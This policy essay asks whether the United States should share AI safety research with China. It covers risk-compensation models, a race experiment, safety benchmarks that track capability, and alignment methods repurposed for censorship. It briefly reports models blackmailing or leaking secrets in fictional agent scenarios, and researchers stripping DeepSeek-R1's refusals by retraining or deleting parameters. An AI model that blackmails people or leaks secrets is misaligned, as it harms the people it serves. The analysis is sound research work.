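RAND raises the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so secrecy only delays them. It answers that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

The objection makes sharing less important, but it doesn't settle whether the United States should share. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China would find a method in time by itself, in which case sharing does neither good nor harm. The expected benefit and harm of sharing both shrink to a fifth. In the first example, the benefit falls from 4 to 0.8 and the harm from 2 to 0.4, so the United States should still share. In the second, the benefit falls from 4 to 0.8 and the harm from 4.8 to 0.96, so it should still withhold.

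The answer can change if China would discover some methods much sooner than others. Chinese developers have commercial and military reasons to make a model follow instructions. They have less reason to study rare failures that may never appear in a product, even if one could be catastrophic. Withholding research on rare failures would then barely limit Chinese power but leave the danger in place.

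There are some signs of such a gap. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic's May 2026 paper found that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. But laboratories can test without publishing, and Anthropic was arguing for tighter restrictions on China. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* also gives its author's impression that fewer people in China deeply understand the danger of misaligned superintelligence, though it attributes this partly to the West's general lead in AI research.

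### Obedience and good values

Another reply is that a truly aligned AI would have good values and refuse to help a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on whose goals the system shares. Better alignment needn't make misuse more likely if the system serves everyone whose interests count morally, but if it serves only a government, its goals don't protect anyone else.

When a state shares an alignment method, the recipient chooses the goals. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a set of written principles, and developers train another model on those judgements. The researchers who introduced the technique warned that it could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A rival could replace the principles with its own, including rules for censorship. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather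 than humanity's.

Some research might reduce the danger of AI takeover without giving a government an AI that it can more easily use as a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest work on limited goals, such as "have fun tonight" rather than "maximize pleasure", because a system whose task has an end has less reason to gather power. They also distinguish an AI that shares its operator's present goals from one that keeps following those goals as they change, which is more useful for a long campaign of conquest or repression. So safer AI need not be more dangerous in the wrong hands, but they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

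Obedience may not prevent every loss of control either. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even if AIs were aligned to particular people or groups, civilisation might drift towards outcomes that no one wants, such as growth for its own sake. If so, a solution to alignment would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than its inventors hope.

### American AI seen from China

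Chinese authors face the same question about American AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) reported a hostile response from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, raised a more personal objection in a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He wants developers to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and writes, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He worries about American AI that works exactly as its owners intend, so better alignment at those companies wouldn't reassure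 him.

A Chinese official could apply the same inequality to American AI, with D as the harm of American dominance. Because the United States is ahead, this official might put g higher than an American would. Both governments could then refuse to help each other, leaving both at greater risk of catastrophe. Governments that reject one-sided help might still accept an exchange, because equal help would make both systems safer without giving either side much of an advantage. The two sides may not have equally useful things to offer, though. In January 2025 RAND judged the United States clearly ahead in technical safety and thought it could learn more from Chinese practice in areas such as incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations require in some form. That experience could help American regulators, but it would do little to offset any gain in Chinese capabilities from American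 methods.

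## Models and experiments on whether safety tools invite more risk

A developer that receives a better safety method can use it to make its next model safer, or to release a more powerful model that it would otherwise have held back. The second use would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. If Chinese developers responded to American research this way, sharing it would prevent fewer disasters than expected, and might even cause some.

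The idea that safety tools invite more risk comes from research on car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, as Trammell recounts in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). Many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR, an American car-racing series, where going slightly faster can decide who wins. AI developers also compete to be first, so economists and political scientists have built models of when a safety improvement would backfire.

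### A cautious version and a bold one

Suppose a developer can release one of two versions of a model. The cautious version has a 40% chance of beating the competition and a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The bold version has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster. The developer faces a safety–performance tradeoff because the more capable version is also more dangerous. If it values winning at 100 and a disaster at −150, the cautious version has an expected value of 37 (40 − 3) and the bold one 30 (60 − 30), so it releases the cautious version.

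Someone then shares a method that cuts the risk of both versions by the same proportion.

| Cut in both risks | Value of cautious version | Value of bold version | Developer releases | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 30 | Cautious | 2% |
| 50% | 38.5 | 45 | Bold | 10% |
| 95% | 39.85 | 58.5 | Bold | 1% |

In this example, halving the risks makes a disaster five times as likely, and any cut between about 26% and 90% does harm. With a smaller cut, the developer stays with the cautious version, which becomes slightly safer, while a larger cut makes the bold version safer than the cautious version used to be. The developer gains from the method in every case because it counts only its own losses from a disaster, not its neighbours'.

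If the developer loses only 60 in a disaster, the bold version has the higher expected payoff even before the risks are halved (48 against 38.8). Halving them then lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. So the same method can do harm when a fairly careful developer uses it and a lot of good when a reckless one does.

The result also depends on which version the method improves. A method that halved only the cautious version's risk would leave the developer's choice unchanged and lower the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Disaster is most likely if the developer wrongly believes that a useless method has halved the risks, because it then releases the bold version at the full 20% risk. This is a reason to send a rival the evidence of a method's failures along with the method.

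### Two states in a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a similar choice in a race between two states. The model applies to AI and other technologies that could give one state power over another. The first state to use the technology successfully wins.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Progress therefore depends partly on luck, and a state that starts behind can overtake the other.

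In each period, the two states decide simultaneously whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 has only one version to deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

Below level 3, deployment can end in victory, disaster or a harmless failure. The chance of disaster is δ₀ if a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys a version one level below that. Weaker versions fail harmlessly more often. When both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first try. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides who goes first. The other state gets its try only if the first try fails harmlessly. If neither state wins and there is no disaster, the race continues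 for another period.

A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much worse a competitor finds its rival's victory than its own. Because e is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. (If nobody ever deploys, each gets a loss smaller than e.)

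The solution is a pair of strategies that neither state would want to change on its own. Each state's choice depends only on the current knowledge levels. Several such pairs can exist, and Stafford and colleagues focus on the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe something close to the best case for the race.

For example, take a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1, each with a 25% chance of moving up in any period. The level-1 version fails harmlessly half the time and the level-2 version 5% of the time, and δ₁ is 5%. A new safety method lowers δ₀ from 22% to 16% for both states. Solving the model for two values of enmity gives these chances that the race ends in disaster:

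| Enmity | Before the safety method | After the safety method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4% | About 17% |
| 0.6 | About 24% | About 17% |

At the lower enmity, both states wait at first. If the leader reaches level 3 before the laggard catches up, it wins safely. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. With the new method, they no longer wait, because a 16% risk is low enough for each state to deploy its most powerful version immediately. At the higher enmity, they already did so when the risk was 22%, so the method only makes deployment safer.

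In general, safety improvements can raise the total risk until the technology reaches a certain level of safety, after which every further improvement lowers it. That level is lower when enmity is higher, because bitter rivals need less reassurance before they deploy everything they have. Passing that level may still leave the world worse off than before the improvements. In the example with enmity of 0.3, cutting δ₀ to 6% brings the total risk down to about 6%, still above the original 4%.

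In this model, a safety improvement reduces accidents most reliably when the rivals are bitter enemies, yet people who see China that way are usually the most reluctant to share anything with it. Enmity itself never helps, as the 24% in the table shows. The model leaves out the objection that many of these people care about most, which is that the method would make Chinese systems more useful to the Chinese government.

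Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to wait until a line of research can reduce the danger substantially, or to work on safer versions of less powerful systems, though they don't conclude that researchers should stop sharing. One of their examples is fully autonomous weapons, which the major powers have been reluctant to field for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might overcome that reluctance even though the weapons would still make such mistakes.

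The results hold in several variations, including one with three states and one in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But the model always gives both states a safety improvement at the same time. It can therefore show what happens after research has spread, but it can't compare sharing the research with withholding it.

### Helping the laggard catch up

Shared research can also narrow the gap between the two states. In the model, more knowledge makes a state both more capable and safer, but lifting the laggard from level 1 to level 2 can either lower or raise the total risk. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles on that technology while it is behind. Helping it catch up then lowers the total risk, because it can achieve the same performance with less danger. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker technology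 has little chance of winning, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so helping it do so raises the total risk.

Chinese developers are only months behind on most measures, so they seem closer to a laggard that could still catch up than to one with little chance. It is unclear whether enmity between the two countries is high enough for the laggard to take more risk.

A leader could instead offer knowledge in return for the laggard leaving the race. According to Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a separate paper by Stafford and Trager found that the leader has a reason to offer this deal if the two are not too close in capability. China seems very unlikely to accept such a deal for AI in general, though a deal over one especially dangerous application might be easier.

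### The performance boundary

Trager, Bova, Stafford, Dafoe and a fifth co-author modeled the safety–performance tradeoff as a curve showing the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research shifts the curve, so the developer can keep the same performance at less risk or get better performance at the same risk. Competition pushes the developer towards better performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to build an interactive version of the model, shows that this pressure can cancel out the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

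The developer can move along the curve only until it reaches what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Better safety methods always lower the risk of a developer already at the boundary, because it can't respond by pushing performance higher. This happened in the example where a disaster cost the developer only 60. A developer below the boundary may offset small safety improvements by raising performance until it reaches the boundary, and total safety rises only after that.

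Modeling Cooperation also notes that overall risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the race. It considers both assumptions restrictive and a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". If so, risk compensation would usually offset part of the gain from sharing.

The cautious-and-bold example depends on the same sort of assumption, since the method halves the risk of both versions. The developer also has only two choices, so the jump from 2% to 10% looks more abrupt than it would with many versions in between. The model assumes, however, that safety research leaves the boundary where it is, but a method that makes AI models more reliable may also help researchers build more powerful ones. Even developers that were going as fast as they could would then compensate somewhat.

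### Risk compensation without a rival

Trammell shows that competition isn't necessary for risk compensation. In his simplest model, a single AI company chooses how capable a system to deploy. The chance that everyone survives is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work (the e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). More capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. The company maximises

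(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Here k is how much the company prefers life without the new system to a catastrophe. The company's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is below k. With k = 1, an increase in safety work S from 1 to 2 leads the company to switch from deploying nothing to deploying a system with only a 61% chance that everyone survives.

| Safety work (S) | Survival if capability has no limit | Survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
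|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Every safety improvement after the first lowers the chance of survival unless capability has a limit. With a limit, the chance falls at first and then recovers, because the company eventually has nothing more to gain by taking risks. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer without tempting pilots to take comparably greater risks.

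Trammell takes the possibility that safety tools increase risk overall more seriously than Modeling Cooperation does. His reason is that an AI company might gain a great deal from a more capable system, whereas a commercial airline gains little by flying recklessly. He still expects the extra risk-taking to cancel only part of the safety gain in most cases. He also points out that a riskier system takes time to build and deploy, and the world is safer in the meantime.

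His analysis favours sharing some things over others. A method that makes only moderately capable systems safer gives a developer a reason to stay with them. Results from dangerous-capability tests may encourage restraint if they show that a model is riskier than its developer believed. Of these, a method that makes the most powerful systems safer is the most likely to tempt a developer into deploying one.

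### When outside help replaces a developer's own work

Shared safety research can fail to make a developer's model safer even if the developer takes no more risk than before. Suppose a developer planned to spend ten months of engineers' time on a misuse filter, and an American laboratory publishes a design that saves four of those months. The developer may use the saved time for product development, in which case its model is only as safe as it would have been without the design. Trammell calls this crowding out of safety work, and reserves the term risk compensation for cases where help leads a developer to deploy more capable systems.

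Crowding out can cancel the safety benefit of sharing, as in the filter example, where the shared design doesn't make the model safer or more dangerous. Risk compensation can leave everyone in more danger than if nobody had shared anything. A government can limit crowding out by requiring a minimum amount of safety work, but that wouldn't stop a developer from using a safer method to justify a bolder release.

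Outside safety research is most likely to crowd out work that developers would pay for themselves. A forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that companies fund safety research until another dollar spent on it brings them no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do some of the commercially useful work, companies can do less of it. More ambitious safety research is less likely to be crowded out, because the companies weren't going to fund it.

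### Newer race models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain racing developers would offset by taking more risk. In his model, three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists, and each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, they put half of their computing power into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

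Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive for all three companies. If they kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tests, this risk compensation cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

The baseline figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements about a future that may not happen. The companies are also racing for a commercial prize, whereas two governments might be racing for power. Gan's estimate is more useful as an example of partial compensation than as a prediction that a third of any shared safety research will be wasted.

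Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that safety progress can even encourage restraint. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while the highest safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. Exceeding that level exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. They can race past it, or keep pace with it and face no risk.

Whether the companies keep pace with the safety line depends on how much growth they give up by doing so. The line moves at a fraction g of the companies' maximum speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the danger beyond the line is a constant rate λ, permanent pacing becomes possible when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being a stable outcome when λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

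With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.6, the thresholds are 0.8 and 1.6 when safety research advances at 20% of its maximum speed, so the companies won't keep pace with it permanently. At 50%, the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 1.0, and either outcome is possible. At 80%, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer stable, because a company gives up less by waiting for safety research that moves quickly.

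This result holds only if the danger begins as soon as a company crosses the safety line. If the danger grows gradually from zero, racing can remain stable however close the speed of safety research comes to the companies' maximum speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume the safety line moves on its own, so they don't model anyone's decision to share research. But their result gives a reason to share research that reliably expands what developers can do safely. Stafford and colleagues show the danger of research that only makes an unsafe choice somewhat safer.

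### An experiment with human players

Models assume that people calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people's actual choices in an experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

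In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by 1.5. Players also earned points each round. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two shared if they were tied.

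A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but these attitudes didn't.

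The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how players behaved in the others. Its members chose unsafe development significantly more often than those in the 60% and 90% groups, which looks like risk compensation. But they still faced much less danger. Even someone who chose unsafe development in every round had only a 10% chance of a setback. A player in the 60% group would reach that level of risk by choosing it in one round out of six, and players in all groups chose it frequently. The results therefore fit players partly compensating for a very large safety improvement, but not detectably for a moderate one.

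The effect in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, which resembles the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. The statistical support is thin, however. When both players had just chosen safe development, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor, with players clearly more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

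The experiment tested racing but not sharing, because players could not give each other safety methods. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had a selfish reason to make a rival safer. An experiment on sharing would need a disaster that hits both players and a safety method that one of them can choose to pass on. It could then compare the choices of players who received the method with those of players who did not.

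### Evidence from real developers

A model can disprove the claim that safety research always makes the world safer and show under what conditions it would backfire, but it can't establish whether those conditions hold. Nobody knows whether enmity between the United States and China is 0.3 or 0.6, or whether either government thinks about disasters as a single player would. A Chinese company, the army and the Communist Party leadership may each weigh the harm from an accident differently. Experiments show how real people respond to a rival, but strangers playing a short game with known odds are a poor stand-in for officials who disagree about the odds.

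It would be most useful to know how much developers are holding back because they fear a disaster. In 2024 a commenter on Trammell's notes argued that they were hardly holding back, which would leave little restraint for a safety method to undo. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint, but thought there was a good chance it would grow as AI became more dangerous. That may be happening now. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several other American AI companies supported the idea. If developers do slow down out of fear, shared safety research could give them a reason to speed up again.

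Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one plausible past case. Trammell suggests that it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Confirming this would require knowing which models those companies had held back, what risks they had feared and whether the method changed their minds. He also warns that companies may respond to a safety improvement long after it appears, so a lack of bolder releases in the first few months proves little.

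Researchers would need the same records from a Chinese developer to learn how it responds to foreign safety research. The records would have to show what it planned to release before it adopted the method, what it released afterwards, and whether it cut its own safety team in between. Without them, the size of risk compensation in the US–China case is a guess, and a government that withholds research for fear of it is giving up a direct safety benefit to avoid a response that nobody has measured.

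## Which safety research also advances capabilities

Some safety methods also make a model more capable, an effect called a capability externality. This effect is more direct than risk compensation, which depends on what a developer chooses to do with a method. A Chinese developer that adopts such a method from an American laboratory gets a stronger model even if it takes no extra risks. The effect is probably large for some kinds of safety research and close to zero for others, so a government that wants to share any research needs to be able to tell them apart.

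### Four risks in four areas

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research by the risks of working on them with a rival. Joint work could advance AI capabilities worldwide, which a state may dislike if it wants the gain for itself. It could help the rival more than its partner, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources the rival gets access to during the work. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. For instance, studying how AI might attack a country's computer networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. It could also let the rival do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

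| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

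Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, does not improve the model. The two sides can also limit the checks to facts they have already agreed to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a rival that helps design a check might build in a way to cheat it. Developing the checks in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make cheating harder.

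Protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents or a rule about what level of danger should stop a release. They get the lowest rating in every column because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to advance their own interests.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. A cluster of chips that two governments buy for safety experiments could also train more capable models, although each government would have some chance of noticing if the other did this. Evaluation means testing what models can do and how safely they behave. Tests of hacking or weapons skills draw on secret expertise, and joint testing may give a rival access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in tests for false or biased content, in research on what makes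 a test reliable, and in tests of the monitoring systems around a model.

These ratings are expert judgements, supported by examples rather than measurements. No rating is higher than moderate, and evaluation is only half a step riskier than verification in three of the four columns. The 22 co-authors all gave Western affiliations, and Chinese officials might worry more than they do about inspectors in Chinese data centres. Bucknall and colleagues don't tell states to avoid the two riskier areas, and they leave the benefits of each area to future work. Leaving out the benefits is a serious gap. Protocols are low-risk partly because they teach a rival little, so they would prevent few accidents unless the rival's problem is failing to apply what it knows.

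Later documents have cited Bucknall and colleagues' assessment loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international meeting of scientists, cites it in support of cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the areas where cooperation is harder. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), was closer to their view. It described some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warned that sharing methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive.

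The four areas also leave out alignment training and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Much of the worry that safety research will also advance capabilities is about these two.

### How safety work raises performance

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training made the small model better at following instructions, and so both more aligned and more useful. In the same year Anthropic found that similar training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of larger models, so the improvement in capabilities was more valuable to the developers with the biggest models.

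Nearly every chatbot developer now uses some training of this type. A newer argument concerns AI systems that do research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. If so, a method that made such a system trustworthy could speed up the development of its successor. The predicted effect is larger than any seen in chatbots, but it has not been measured.

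Safety research can drift into capability research. Scalable oversight began as a search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Ren, Basart and colleagues observed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that people increasingly used the term for giving a model feedback on its intermediate steps to make it better at mathematics. A developer can use a method that finds errors in proofs either to catch a deceptive model or to train a model to do better mathematics.

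Elicitation is the set of techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. If a tester checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack doesn't get that performance, the test will understate the risk. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of instructing a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Some developers later added this to their models' standing instructions. Many current models write out their reasoning without being told, so the technique probably adds little now. But a new technique that worked as well would be just as easy to copy, and a tester who shared it with a rival would also be giving the rival a way to improve its products.

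A developer that wants a model with a dangerous skill can also use a test of that skill to measure its progress, and RAND warned in January 2025 that a test of hacking ability could serve as training material. Bucknall and colleagues think that elicitation and testing advance the global frontier little compared with work aimed specifically at improving models. Sharing is more dangerous when the recipient country is behind, because it can gain from techniques that the leader already uses.

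Interpretability research may make models more capable by improving their design. According to RAND, discoveries about how models work internally have in a few cases inspired changes to their basic building blocks that made them more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers, who can't buy the most advanced chips. RAND does not estimate how much computing power these changes saved, and "a few cases" suggests that most interpretability research has had no such effect.

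### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues used data to test whether AI models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models. If they are, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The researchers began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings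 are in the same order, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
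| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, MT-Bench, which developers used to test alignment, was another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. Small differences in design could matter, as two versions of a bias test called BBQ had correlations with capability of 76.8% and −37.3%.

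A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities suggests that Chinese models will improve on that benchmark anyway as they become more capable, so foreign safety research has less to add. It doesn't prove that safety research improves capabilities, because it may only mean that larger models do better on both kinds of test. The negative correlations mark problems that get worse as models become more capable. Research on these problems is more useful to share, because ordinary progress won't solve them.

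Desai, Truong and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. The patterns held for models from both before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that the 2024 findings applied only to an early generation of models.

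BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, turned out to be a poor test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

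Refusal was the main exception. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests formed their own group, and models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found something similar with eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. The scores reflected three separate abilities, including strictness in refusing, and a single common factor explained only 47% of the variation. Asking whether safety in general goes along with capability is therefore misleading, because strict refusal can make a model less useful, while better moral knowledge usually comes with a more capable model.

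The results differ again for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general knowledge with behaviour in about 20 models. Models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is the maximum), but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaking shrank to −0.16, so the apparent harm from capability may have come from the choice of models. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on who built them. This fits the idea that developers' choices can improve safety without improving knowledge, but doesn't prove it.

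Wang and colleagues also give a reason not to decide what to share based on a single score. In one of their benchmarks, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could distinguish some safe records from unsafe ones.

All these studies compare different models, but a capability externality is a change in one model. To measure it, a developer would have to test the same model's safety and capability before and after applying the safety method. Some of the clearest evidence of this kind comes from people who removed a form of alignment they disliked.

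### The same methods in a censor's hands

A method that makes a model follow its developer's values also works for a developer who wants to censor information. This differs from other dual use because the model need not become more capable. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, match each common alignment method to a way of controlling information. Before training, a developer can remove texts about bomb-making or texts about a massacre. During later training, it can reward the model for refusing to give dangerous instructions or for refusing to criticise a government. Once the model is in use, a filter can block either kind of answer.

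Chinese rules require AI developers to check their models' answers and refusals. According to Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator reportedly tells companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions for refusal concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. American companies train models to refuse requests for weapons in much the same way.

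Several recent tests show the results:

- *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, for example about the Tiananmen Square killings. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving the critical ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the drop was 55 points. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims.
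- In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed 128 answers in Chinese to politically sensitive questions. They found Communist Party framing in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek. Z.ai's GLM gave factually accurate answers, so Chinese developers don't all censor to the same degree.

In such tests, a refusal caused by censorship can look like safety. *InfoOps Bench* mainly tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, and censorship explained part of the Chinese models' reluctance. But refusals aren't always due to censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, an American model from Meta, also refused political requests with negligible malicious intent.

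Researchers disagree about whether DeepSeek-R1's censorship comes from its trained parameters or from something outside them, such as a filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to the model. Its answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but a copy running on Amazon's cloud showed no such difference, which suggests that some of the censorship lies outside the parameters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the censorship is in the parameters, since it persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained to imitate R1. Both may contribute, and the findings can depend on which version people test.

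R1 also offers a rough before-and-after test. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers trained the model further on factual answers to questions it had refused. The retrained versions refused fewer political questions and kept their ability to reason. Other researchers removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship and largely preserved the model's benchmark scores. At least in this case, developers could change a model's political values with little effect on its capability. The same is probably true of many refusals that protect against misuse, so sharing research on them would carry fairly little risk of advancing capabilities.

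Interpretability research has the same political dual use. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool for comparing the internals of two models. The tool found a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that the researchers link to alignment with the Chinese government, and they designed 30 questions to test how the feature affects answers. Such a tool could help auditors expose censorship, but censors could also try to use it to strengthen the feature.

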